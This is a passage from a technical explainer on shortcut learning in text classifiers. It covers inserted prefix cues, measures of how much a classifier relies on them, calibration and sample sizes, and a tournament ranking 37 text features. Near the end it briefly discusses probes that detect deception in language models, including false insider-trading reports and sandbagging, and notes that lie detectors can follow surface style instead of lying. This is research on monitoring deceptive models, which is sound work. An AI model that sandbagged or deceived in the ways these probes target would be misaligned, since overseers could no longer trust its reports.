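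Dranker and colleagues' prefixes also matched the label 80% of the time on average and were otherwise split evenly between the wrong labels. But with random prefixes, their BERT scored only about 4 points below the model trained without prefixes. Using the sentences alone, BERT is right about 89% of the time on SNLI, compared with 79% for Clark and colleagues' network on MNLI, so there were fewer uncertain pairs where a prefix could change the prediction.

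### What a planted cue leaves out

The usual objection to these experiments is that real data don't contain such prefixes, and Grunenwald and colleagues accept this about their own work. They describe inserted cues as "controlled proxies" for real shortcuts, which are more diffuse, and say that inserted tokens do not capture gradual differences in style, word choice or text organisation. A prefix is also a single token in a fixed position, which makes it about as easy to detect as a cue can be. A classifier may well rely less on a natural cue of the same strength.

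Natural cues are harder to remove than planted ones because they carry part of the meaning, so success against a planted cue may overstate how well a method will work on natural ones. The best of Clark and colleagues' methods raised the recurrent network's accuracy on the shifted Indicator test from 69.4% to 76.8%, most of the way back to 78.9%. On HANS, where the cue is word overlap, the best method raised the same network's accuracy from 50.6% to only 53.7%, and random guessing scores 50%.

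But natural cues make it hard to tell what caused a failure, a problem that a prefix avoids. Dranker and colleagues also sorted SNLI pairs by whether the natural cues in the hypothesis pointed to the right label. An ordinarily trained BERT scored 97% on pairs where they did and 63% on pairs where they pointed to a wrong one. Some of that 34-point gap must reflect harder examples, because annotators disagreed with one another far more often on the misleading pairs. This makes it hard to compare the gap with the prefix results, which suggested much weaker reliance.

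A middle course is to select examples instead of editing them. Grunenwald and colleagues used a collection of 397,000 biographies labelled with profession and gender, and trained a classifier to tell two professions apart, one mostly male and one mostly female. They picked the training examples so that gender fitted the stereotype 99% of the time in one half and 80% in the other, then reversed the correlation in the test set. This method lets researchers control the strength of a cue that occurs naturally in the text, spread over names, pronouns and much else.

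Classifiers trained in the ordinary way averaged 43% accuracy over ten pairs of professions, below the 50% expected from guessing. The average was 28% for the five pairs most similar in meaning, such as physician and nurse, and 58% for the five least similar, such as rapper and nurse. Here too, the classifiers seem to have relied more on the cue when the text left more doubt. Selecting examples has its own drawback, though, because the reversed and unreversed tests use biographies of different people, so the experimenter cannot change the cue and keep the text the same.

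## How do you measure a classifier's reliance on the prefix?

Reliance is how far a classifier's predictions depend on the prefix while the rest of the text stays the same. Most measures of it come from two accuracies: *r*, the accuracy when the prefix names the true label, and *w*, the accuracy when it names a wrong one, averaged over the wrong prefixes. With *K* labels, and with *a* for the share of training prefixes that name the true label, three of the four test conditions follow from these:

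- matched accuracy = *a* · *r* + (1 − *a*) · *w*
- random accuracy = *r*/*K* + (1 − 1/*K*) · *w*
- reversed accuracy = *w*

Accuracy without a prefix can't be calculated from *r* and *w*, so it has to be measured separately. The table shows all four for some invented classifiers, with three labels and a cheating rate of 0.9, which makes *a* 93.3%.

| What the classifier does | Matched | Random | Reversed | Absent |
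|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the text | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses the text, and the prefix where the text is unclear | 96% | 79% | 70% | 90% |
| Outputs the label the prefix names, and uses the text if there is no prefix | 93% | 33% | 0% | 90% |
| Uses only the text, but a missing prefix disrupts it | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% |

An ordinary held-out test set measures matched accuracy, which is lowest here for the two classifiers that don't use the prefix. Reversed accuracy separates the first three rows best. No single accuracy measures reliance on the prefix, because a low score can also mean the classifier is poor at the task.

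Measuring reliance on a cue takes a comparison between conditions. Asael and colleagues make this point about "hard" test sets, which contain only the examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. They trained T5, a language model with 11 billion weights, on SNLI in two ways. The ordinary classifier scored 92.8% on the full test set and 85.0% on the hard examples. A version designed to ignore cues in the hypothesis scored 76.8% and 78.5%, respectively. The ordinary classifier was better on the hard examples, but its accuracy fell by 7.8 points between the two tests, while the other's rose slightly.

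### The gap, and what to divide it by

In their prefix experiment, Asael and colleagues subtracted random accuracy from matched accuracy. Written with *r* and *w*, this is

gap = (*a* − 1/*K*) · (*r* − *w*).

The first factor depends on the dataset, not the classifier. If a classifier is 30 points more accurate with a right prefix than with a wrong one, its gap is 18 points at a cheating rate of 0.9 but only 6 points at 0.3. So when the gap grows with the cheating rate, as it did for their ordinary classifier, part of the growth comes from the measure itself.

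Dividing the gap by that of a prefix-only classifier, one that always outputs the label the prefix names, removes this factor. Such a classifier has an *r* of 1 and a *w* of 0, so its gap is *a* − 1/*K*, and

normalised reliance = gap / (*a* − 1/*K*) = *r* − *w*.

A score of 0 means the prefix makes no difference to accuracy, and 1 means it determines every answer. Asael and colleagues do not divide their gap, so this score extends their measure.

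In the Indicator version of MNLI, the prefix names the true label 80% of the time. A prefix-only classifier would score 80% with matched digits and 33.3% with random ones, a gap of 46.7 points. The network that Clark and colleagues trained scored 86.5% and 69.4%, a gap of 17.1 points. Its normalised reliance is therefore 17.1/46.7, or about 0.37. Clark and colleagues do not report this ratio, which is calculated here from their accuracies.

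The divisor has to match how the experimenter assigned the prefixes. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), a prefix that does not name the true label always names one of the two wrong labels. At a rate of 0.9, a prefix-only classifier therefore has a gap of 56.7 points, compared with 60 under He and colleagues' rule. Experimenters also need to describe exactly how they assigned the test prefixes. The paper describes its test prefixes as random and reports that a small network's accuracy fell to 0% at the same rate. But a prefix-only classifier would score 33% if the prefixes were drawn equally from the three labels, and 0% only if every prefix were wrong.

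The score also assumes that a prefix makes its own label more likely. In Clark and colleagues' Excluder data, the digit matches the true label only 3% of the time, and the score is −0.51. It is negative because the network was more accurate when the digit matched a wrong label. A more natural reference here seems to be a classifier that rules out the digit's label and guesses between the other two. It would be 48.5% accurate in training and 33.3% accurate with random digits, a gap of 15.2 points. The network's gap was 15.5 points, so its score on this scale is slightly above 1, even though it clearly used the sentences as well. For cues that work by elimination, it is safer to report *r* and *w* themselves.

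#### Agreement with the prefix

Asael and colleagues also calculated the correlation between a classifier's predictions and those of the prefix-only classifier. Their main figures come from the test with random prefixes. With matched prefixes, a classifier that labelled every text perfectly without using the prefix would still agree with the prefix-only classifier 93.3% of the time at a cheating rate of 0.9.

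A simpler, related measure is the average probability that the classifier gives to the label the prefix names. With three labels and random prefixes, this should be about 33% if the prefix has no effect. Clark and colleagues found an average of 22.5% for one of the networks they had trained to resist the cue, on the Dependent examples whose last token marked the digit as unreliable. That network had overcorrected, giving the digit's label less probability than chance. Low accuracy would have revealed a problem, but not that the network was avoiding the digit's label.

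### Swapping the prefix on one text at a time

All the measures so far are averages over a test set, and averages can hide changes that cancel out. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, set a stricter standard. Let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been if an irrelevant feature had the value *z*. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant to that feature if

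*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

for all values *z* and *z*′. For most features, nobody can observe both versions of the same text. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive weaker conditions that people can check on ordinary data. One of them, for tasks in which the label shapes the text, is that among examples with the same true label, predictions should be independent of the feature.

A classifier that ignores the prefix will pass that check, but one that relies on it can pass too. Suppose a classifier labels 10 of 100 neutral pairs "entailment" with one prefix and a different 10 with another, and gets the rest right. Its accuracy and distribution of predictions are the same with both prefixes, but 20 predictions changed. When the prefix is inserted, a script can produce both versions of each text, so the experimenter can test directly whether each prediction stays the same.

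The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes when only the prefix changes:

flip rate = (number of texts with *ŷ*(prefix 1) ≠ *ŷ*(prefix 2)) / (number of texts),

where *ŷ* is the predicted label. With three prefixes there are three possible swaps per text, and the result is their average. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which simulates how susceptible different groups are to misinformation, uses this measure with a cue that it removes or alters. After full fine-tuning, the language model Qwen changed 11% of its predictions on one test set. A version with only its output head trained changed none.

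The flip rate between right and wrong prefixes can't be smaller than *r* − *w*. In the Indicator experiment, replacing a right digit with a wrong one must therefore have changed at least about 37% of the predictions. The flip rate can be larger than *r* − *w* because some flips don't affect accuracy. If a classifier calls an entailed pair neutral after the neutral prefix and a contradiction after the contradiction prefix, it relies on the prefix but is wrong both times. A flip doesn't always show a learned shortcut, because a fragile classifier may change its answer after any edit. It therefore helps to count separately the flips towards the label that the new prefix names.

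#### The change in log-odds

A prefix can also shift a classifier's probabilities without changing its answer. To measure this, take a text with true label *y* and a wrong label *t*, and compare the log-odds under the two prefixes:

shift = ln[*p*(*t*)/*p*(*y*)] with the prefix for *t* − ln[*p*(*t*)/*p*(*y*)] with the prefix for *y*.

Suppose a classifier gives the true label a probability of 98% after the right prefix but 70% after the wrong one. The label's log-odds fall by 3.0 nats, but the classifier still predicts it, so the shift doesn't affect accuracy or the flip rate.

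Ravuru and Srivastava used the average change in probability instead. They counted a cue as exploited only if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than a set minimum and the fall was significant in a paired t-test. Probabilities are easier to read than log-odds, but the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. A shift of 3 nats raises a probability of 50% to 95%, but one of 99% only to 99.95%. *Belief-Sim* averages the absolute change in probability, which also doesn't show whether the probability rose or fell.

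Log-odds let you compare the classifier's use of the prefix with the best possible use. At a cheating rate of 0.9, each prefix favours its own label by 28 to 1, or 3.3 nats. Replacing the prefix for *y* with the one for *t* removes the advantage for *y* and adds an equal one for *t*, so an ideal learner's log-odds would shift by 6.7 nats. A larger shift means the classifier gives the prefix more weight than the training data justify.

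Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, make this comparison part of their measure. They work with artificial data that have one shortcut feature and one intended feature. A model's reliance is how closely its decisions follow the shortcut minus how closely they follow the intended feature, measured on 900 test points that cover all combinations evenly. Then

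shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier,

on a scale from −1 to +1. This answers a different question from the normalised score. A classifier that made perfect use of a prefix could have high normalised reliance and a shortcut bias of zero, and it would still fail when the prefix stopped predicting the label.

The main weakness of log-odds is that they depend on the classifier's overall confidence. Halving all the scores it converts into probabilities would halve every shift without changing any prediction. A few texts with extreme probabilities can also dominate the average, so the median is worth reporting too.

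### The loss from biased training

The loss compares two classifiers instead of two prefixes:

loss = random accuracy after training with random prefixes − random accuracy after training with biased prefixes.

For Indicator, the difference is 78.9 − 69.4, or 9.6 points when calculated from the unrounded scores. This is how much the bias hurts performance once the prefix has become useless. It understates the harm done by a wrong digit, because a third of the random digits are right.

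The loss also includes damage unrelated to relying on the prefix at test time. Even the model that He and colleagues trained only on randomly prefixed examples lost some accuracy at high cheating rates, because it had few such examples to learn from. A classifier trained on biased data may likewise have learned less about the task. A large loss with a small flip rate would suggest that this weaker learning is the main problem.

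### Why a small gain proves little

Testing a classifier with a reversed prefix, which points to the wrong label, avoids the ceiling problem that arises with a matching prefix. A classifier that is 95% accurate without the prefix can gain at most 5 points from a matching one, so a gain of 4 points could reflect either slight or almost complete reliance. A reversed prefix can lower the same classifier's accuracy by up to 95 points. In general, if *A* is the accuracy without help from the prefix, the gain cannot exceed 1 − *A* and the loss cannot exceed *A*.

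Eshuijs and colleagues inserted actor names into film reviews. Averaged over the two classes, a matching name raised accuracy by 15 points, while a misleading one lowered it by 33.

The ceiling has less effect on the gap between matched and random accuracy, because two thirds of random prefixes are wrong when there are three labels. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* defines shortcut bias only by performance on samples where two features conflict, as they do under a reversed prefix.

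Reversed accuracy also has a floor, so it can't be used to measure further increases in reliance once a model gets almost every text with a misleading cue wrong, as Eshuijs and colleagues' model did with the more common names. Log-odds can still be used to measure those increases.

### Why leaving out the prefix is a different test

A random prefix gives the classifier a familiar kind of input with a cue that no longer predicts the label. What a missing prefix does depends on how the training set was built:

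- **Only one class had the prefix.** Its absence then indicates the other class, as in the letter experiment of Belinkov and colleagues.
- **Every example had a prefix.** Nothing in training determined what the classifier should do with a bare text, so it may use the text or fall back on a favourite label.
- **Some examples of every class had none.** If the proportion was the same in each class, absence is both familiar and uninformative.

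In the second case, the absent condition can make a classifier's reliance on the prefix look smaller or larger than it is. In the table at the start of this section, the third classifier scores 90% on bare texts although it follows every prefix it sees, and the fourth drops to 60% although it never uses a prefix.

Tests that add text have a similar problem. One set of stress tests for NLI appends phrases such as "false is not true" to see whether a negation word misleads the classifier. He et al. ran these tests on a simple classifier that uses only negation words and word overlap, which should have failed badly. It lost little accuracy, so they suspect that the phrases affect other models in some way beyond the negation word.

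### Good calibration does not rule out shortcuts

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

error = Σ over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

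A prefix-only classifier can be perfectly calibrated on matched examples. At a cheating rate of 0.9, it is right on 93.3% of them, so if its confidence is always 93.3%, its calibration error is 0. With random prefixes, its confidence would be the same, but it would be right only a third of the time, for a calibration error of 0.60. Measuring calibration can therefore reveal the shortcut on a shifted test set, but not on data like the training set.

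Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for the same pattern in five fine-tuned models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight datasets. On the news topics of AG News, all five models had a calibration error of 0.01, and 92% to 97% of their predictions relied on shortcuts by the study's count. Bihani and Rayz conclude that models which seem better calibrated use more shortcuts, but their figures better support the weaker claim that calibration error, high or low, is a poor guide to shortcut use. On a hate-speech dataset, the share of shortcut predictions was almost the same, at 92% to 95%, but the calibration error was between 0.36 and 0.48.

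Their count also overstates reliance on spurious words, because it includes any prediction whose most influential words are among those most strongly associated with the predicted label. A prediction based on "president" would count in a story about world politics, even though the word is reasonable evidence there. They estimated each word's influence from the model's gradients and did not swap words to see whether the prediction changed.

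### How many texts and training runs?

Two kinds of chance error affect all these measures. One comes from the choice of test texts. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* texts, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

It is widest when *p* is 50%. About 2,400 texts keep it within 2 points either way, and about 9,600 within 1 point.

Clark and colleagues' two Indicator tests both use MNLI's matched development set, which has 9,815 pairs. Treating them as separate samples gives the gap a standard error of

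√[(0.865 × 0.135 + 0.694 × 0.306) / 9,815] = 0.0058.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 1.1 points, so the interval for the gap runs from 16.0 to 18.3 points, and the interval for normalised reliance runs from 0.34 to 0.39. The true interval is probably a little narrower, because the two tests use the same sentences.

Sharing sentences helps most when reliance is slight. Suppose that, on 3,000 texts, a classifier scores 91% with right prefixes and 88% with wrong ones. If these were different texts, the 3-point difference would be uncertain by 1.6 points either way. Now suppose they are the same texts, and that the wrong prefix spoils 3.5% of the answers and corrects 0.5%. The standard error depends only on the answers that changed:

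√[(0.035 + 0.005 − 0.03²) / 3,000] = 0.0036,

which makes the uncertainty 0.7 points. Separate samples would need nearly five times as many texts to match that.

The other kind of error comes from training, and no number of test texts reduces it. Dranker and colleagues' biased BERT had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs when every prefix was wrong. With that spread, the 95% interval for the average accuracy over several seeds is:

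| Training runs | Uncertainty of the average |
|---|---|
| 3 | ± 3.7 points |
| 5 | ± 1.9 points |
| 10 | ± 1.1 points |
| 20 | ± 0.7 points |

These figures use the t-distribution because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Three runs are common in published work but often too few. Asael and colleagues used three, and the gaps they report have standard deviations from 0.1 to 8.5 points. The model with the largest standard deviation saw only the words shared by premise and hypothesis. Its average gap was 47 points, with a 95% interval of about 26 to 68.

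Suppose five runs give normalised reliance scores of 0.31, 0.34, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.41. The mean is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.038, so the interval is 0.36 ± 2.78 × 0.038/√5, or 0.31 to 0.41. If all five runs use the same 3,000 test texts, the choice of texts adds an uncertainty of about 0.02 that the spread between runs does not include. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total uncertainty is still about 0.05. Here, extra training runs would narrow the interval much faster than extra texts.

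## Which feature does a classifier follow when two predict the label equally well?

At a cheating rate of 1.0, the prefix and the text predict the training labels equally well, and the classifiers trained by He and colleagues used the prefix. Other researchers have varied the competing features to find out what determines which one a classifier uses.

### Extractability and evidence

BERT's failure on HANS was puzzling because BERT's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a text) seemed to contain the information the task required. Researchers often check for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

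Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that two quantities explain such failures. Extractability is how easily a model can learn to detect a feature after pretraining. Evidence is how often the fine-tuning data contain counterexamples, meaning examples that have the spurious feature but not the intended one.

They measured extractability as a minimum description length (MDL). Imagine sending someone a list that says which texts have the feature, when that person already has the texts. Both sides train the same classifier on the part of the list sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The cost in bits is

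MDL = −Σ over blocks of log₂ *p*(labels in the block | classifier trained on the earlier blocks).

A feature that the classifier learns from a few examples has a low minimum description length (MDL). The presence of the word "dog" has a lower MDL than "dog" as the subject of "run". Relative extractability is MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*), where *s* is the spurious feature and *t* is the intended one. A value above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to learn.

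Their first experiment used a small network without pretraining and sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, which cost about 400 bits. The intended feature varied:

| Intended feature | MDL |
|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 290 bits |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 176,000 bits |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242,000 bits |
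| The first and last numbers are equal | 398,000 bits |

When the intended feature was the number 1, the network made no errors on counterexamples once they made up 0.1% of its training data. When it had to compare the first and last numbers, it kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the training examples contradicted that rule.

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models on 20 datasets to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones. The spurious features included length, tense and, in one case much like a prefix, a particular word such as "often" at the start of the grammatical sentences. For each dataset they found the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect. This rate tended to be lower when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for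 RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, models used it even if the two always occurred together.

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations do not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature. The two measurements are also closely related, because to estimate MDL(*t*) on the English sentences, they trained the whole model to separate counterexamples from sentences with both features, the same distinction that the fine-tuned classifier had to learn.

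#### Knowing a feature and preferring it

A model can represent a feature long before it follows that feature over an equally predictive one. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature, such as whether the first word is "the", fit the labels equally well. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which had seen about 30 billion.

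Even versions with little pretraining could learn the grammatical features when nothing else fitted the labels, but they relied on surface features when both fitted equally well. Only the public version relied on the grammatical features with some regularity in that case. This is compatible with Lovering and colleagues' account, because a feature that can be extracted may still be harder to extract than a competing one.

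The same two quantities matter when training uses rewards instead of labels. In one task from *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023), each prompt began with a rating out of ten. GPT-2 earned a reward for continuing with positive text if the rating was above six and with negative text otherwise. The spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating, so both features were at the start of the prompt. GPT-2 needed counterexamples in 5% of its training prompts to do well on low ratings with "review" in front. An easier intended feature required 1%, and one based on counting spaces required 50%. These figures exclude runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so they describe only training that had otherwise worked.

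#### More data helps only if some of it disagrees

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned description length into a prediction about the size of the dataset. They assume that a learner picks the rule with the lowest total cost,

cost = *L* + *N* · *D*,

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* the number of training examples, and *D* the extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A simple rule has a low *L* and wins on small datasets. A complex rule with a lower *D* overtakes it when

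*N* > (*L* of the complex rule − *L* of the simple rule) / (*D* of the simple rule − *D* of the complex rule).

In the prefix designs, suppose the text always determines the label, and a rule for reading the text takes 10,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure) than a rule for reading the prefix. With three labels and a cheating rate of 0.9, the prefix rule needs 0.42 extra bits per example to specify the label, so the text rule gives the shorter total description after about 24,000 examples. At a rate of 0.99, the prefix rule needs only 0.064 extra bits per example, and the switch comes after about 155,000 examples. At 1.0, it needs no extra bits, so no amount of data leads to a switch.

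In tests with coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts. They also identified the risk that a learner with enough data could adopt an even more complex rule that combines every available cue, including the prefix.

### A tournament between 37 features

Lovering and colleagues compared pairs of features one at a time. A 2026 feature-strength study from a Redwood Research project tested whether a single number for each feature could predict its results against all the others.

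The study's main example pairs language with content. The training data contain only Spanish code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y. A classifier can fit them by recognising Spanish or by recognising code. The other two cells of the grid show which it learned:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, label Y |

The fine-tuned classifier followed language rather than content, labeling Spanish prose as X and English code as Y. A classifier that followed content would have assigned the opposite labels.

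The researchers repeated this with 37 text features, including formal style, questions, medical topics, capital letters, lying and several inserted marks. A language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that each passage had the intended features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics. Of the possible pairs, 663 made a workable grid. The researchers trained on each pair twice, once on each diagonal of the grid, for a total of 1,326 training runs.

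They ran most contests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. To fine-tune it, they put each passage in a prompt that asked for X or Y and trained all the model's weights on the answer. For comparison, they left the language model unchanged and trained linear probes, which multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results. One probe used the activations averaged over the passage, and another used those at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

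#### From contests to ratings

The result of a contest is a margin in nats. For language against code, it is

margin = ½ × (log-odds of X over Y on Spanish prose + log-odds of Y over X on English code).

If these log-odds were 12 and 8, the margin would be 10 nats in favour of language. A negative margin would be a win for code. The researchers then looked for strengths *S* such that, for every pair of features *A* and *B*,

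margin of *A* over *B* ≈ *S*(*A*) − *S*(*B*).

Elo ratings in chess work similarly. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers is the forecast. Only differences matter, so adding 5 to every strength changes nothing. The researchers fitted the strengths to the measured margins by least squares.

When each pair of features was left out in turn and the strengths were recalculated from the rest, the ratings correctly predicted the winner for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

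This supports the idea of a general ranking, but rating a new feature still requires testing it, because each prediction relied on how the same two features had done against dozens of others. In every contest, both features also predicted the label perfectly, equivalent to a cheating rate of 1.0. The strengths therefore measure which feature a classifier prefers when the training data support both equally, and a feature that wins here could lose if the training set contained counterexamples.

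The researchers had considerable doubts about their own rigour. AI tools did most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers judged the project slightly below the standard of an interim report from a research training programme. They thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall story was right at about 80%. They worried most about the passage generation, which they had only spot-checked.

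Some of the checks make a simple artefact less likely. Passage length predicted which feature the classifier followed only 53% of the time, and topic 50%. On a sample of 100 pairs, the probe rankings for four other models correlated with the original at 0.98 or more, and the fine-tuning rankings at 0.82 to 0.92. The ranking held up less well when six features competed at once, so it may not carry over to tasks with many labels and many cues.

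### Strong marks and weak meanings

Several of the 37 features were marks that a script inserted. One was a fixed opening sentence, "For general reference.", which counts as a prefix here. Others were a fixed closing sentence, a signature, an emoji, the word "walnut", the invented word "vornetic" and the random string "xq7#Kp2v". Each mark appeared in only one class, so its absence was also a cue, as in Belinkov and colleagues' letter experiment.

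Features that run through a whole passage, such as Spanish or leetspeak (which replaces letters with digits, as in "l33t"), were among the strongest. An inserted mark takes up only a few words, so it changes the average activations only slightly. Yet many of these marks were much stronger in fine-tuning than you would expect from that small change. A researcher who judged a prefix harmless because it barely changes a model's average activations could be badly wrong.

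Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest features. A classifier meant to detect lies is thus at particular risk of following a style or stray mark instead if all the lies in its training data share one. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning strengthened all these features, especially harmfulness, but most still ranked low.

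In one test, lying lost even though every sentence of the lying passages was flagrantly false. A classifier trained on first-person lies and impersonal truths saw an impersonal passage claiming that the largest muscle is the eardrum. It classified the passage by its impersonal voice, with a margin of 8 nats, or odds of about 3,000 to 1. Across all features with adjustable intensity, exaggerating the losing feature moved fine-tuned classifiers towards it by 3.7 nats on average. That was enough to reverse many close contests but not the decisive ones, which had margins of 10 to 30 nats.

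A weak feature may still be present in the model. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes to detect deception in role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. They scored the probes by the chance that a deceptive response ranks above an honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe on all the activations scored 0.71 on false reports about insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

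Yoo and Skapars then restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 directions in the activations. The scores rose by 0.22 and 0.23, even though the probe still learned its weights only from the role-playing data. The model had represented deception in a form that transfers, but the unrestricted probe had relied on surface features of the role-playing texts. Yoo and Skapars chose the directions using labelled examples from the new datasets, so someone without such examples might not reach these scores.

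### Why a probe follows the larger difference

For probes, a short calculation explains both who wins and why one number per feature is enough. Treat the average activations of a passage as a vector, a list of numbers with a length and a direction. Let **a** be the difference between the average Spanish and English passages, and **b** the difference between the average code and prose passages. If the two effects simply add up around a midpoint **m**, the four cells are:

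| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | **m** + ½**a** + ½**b** | **m** + ½**a** − ½**b** |
| English | **m** − ½**a** + ½**b** | **m** − ½**a** − ½**b** |

The training classes are Spanish code and English prose, and the difference between them is **a** + **b**. A strongly regularised linear probe, which training penalises for large weights, points roughly in this direction. To classify a new passage, it measures how far the passage lies from the midpoint in that direction. For Spanish prose, the result is

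(**a** + **b**) · (½**a** − ½**b**) = ½(|**a**|² − |**b**|²),

where the dot multiplies two vectors and |**a**| is the length of **a**. The terms that mix **a** and **b** cancel. If language has a length of 3 and code a length of 1, the score is ½(9 − 1) = 4. It is positive, so the probe labels Spanish prose like Spanish code. For English code the score is −4, and the probe again follows language.

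The score is the difference between two numbers, each of which depends on only one feature. The ratings have exactly this form, with ½|**a**|² as the strength of language. In the study, the probe strengths closely followed the size of each feature's effect on the average activations, even for unusual features such as random strings and capital letters. The fit is only approximate because real features do not add up perfectly and averaging discards word order.

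Length matters because of the penalty on large weights. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that this penalty can be written as

Σ over directions *k* of *v*ₖ² / *λ*ₖ,

where *λ*ₖ is the variance of the activations in direction *k* and *v*ₖ is how much the probe relies on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. Relying on a direction with a variance of 9 costs a ninth as much as relying equally on one with a variance of 1. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, which removes the discount.

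Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on MNLI, where negation words were the spurious feature. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and may sometimes be needed to classify a sentence pair. In the Spanish example, whitening could not separate language from code, because the two change together in every training passage.

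### Why fine-tuning is harder to predict

The calculation assumes that the activations stay fixed, but fine-tuning changes them and can strengthen any route that carries useful information to the answer. Eshuijs and colleagues found such a route in GPT-2, where a few attention heads copied information from an actor's name to the position of the answer.

A fixed opening sentence could benefit in the same way. If it takes up four of a passage's 200 tokens and changes the activations only there, averaging over the passage shrinks the change to 2% of its original size. An attention head can instead put all its weight on those four positions. The feature-strength researchers suspect that attention explains why inserted marks were unexpectedly strong, but they did not confirm it.

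A feature's fine-tuning strength had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the size of its effect on the averaged activations, and 0.85 with its effect at the last token of the prompt, where attention has already gathered information for the answer. In prefix experiments, the last-token probe is therefore a better substitute for a fine-tuned classifier than the averaged probe, which is a poor one. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also steered fine-tuned classifiers much more than probes.

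Experiments on artificial data suggest that nonlinearity also biases networks toward features that are larger in the input. Hermann and colleagues gave networks two features that each matched the label 90% of the time, but made one much larger. Networks relied more on the larger feature, and when the size difference was big enough, they did so even if that feature was less reliable. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce the bias, and further layers increased it.

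This is compatible with the probes' strong tendency to follow large features. Neither of Hermann and colleagues' features predicted the label perfectly, so the features disagreed in some cases, and a linear model could learn from those cases how much weight to give each. Spanish code and English prose contain no such cases, so the penalty on large weights determines which feature the model follows.

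### Near-ties and reversals

When two features were about equally strong, the fine-tuned classifier often used neither. In about 40% of such runs, it confidently gave the same label to nearly every passage. The margin does not reveal this failure. If a classifier answers X with log-odds of 10 on both Spanish prose and English code, the first counts as 10 nats for language and the second as 10 nats against it, so the margin is zero, as it would be for a classifier that was undecided about every passage. Reporting the two test cells separately distinguishes the two classifiers.

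Retraining on the same data, in which two features predicted the label almost equally well, sometimes changed which feature the classifier followed. A single model can also follow one feature in some answers and the other feature in the rest. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 sums that fitted two rules equally well, and the model's answers followed one rule 65% of the time and the other 35%.

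The ratings also assume that it makes no difference which values of the two features go together. For probes, the calculation gives a reason. Training on Spanish prose and English code turns the probe's direction into **a** − **b**, and its score for Spanish code is

(**a** − **b**) · (½**a** + ½**b**) = ½(|**a**|² − |**b**|²),

the same as before. Fine-tuning mostly gave similar results both ways too, but with some clear exceptions. A classifier trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones learned mood. When the researchers trained it on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence. Sycophancy changed places with hedging in the same way, and argumentative structure with an inserted string.

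Most of these reversals involved features whose effects on the activations were correlated. But other correlated pairs did not reverse, and the researchers found no rule that predicted which would. These reversals are another reason to repeat a prefix experiment with the prefixes rotated among the labels.

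## Do large language models still learn inserted tokens as shortcuts?

Many of the classifiers discussed so far were versions of BERT or smaller networks, and training changed all of their weights. People who fine-tune larger models often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead, because it needs much less memory. Mateos Salles and colleagues found that models trained this way still learn an inserted token as a shortcut, and sometimes rely on it almost completely. The study's conclusions about what makes the problem better or worse are less certain.

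For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, a model fine-tuned with LoRA uses

*W* + *BA*,

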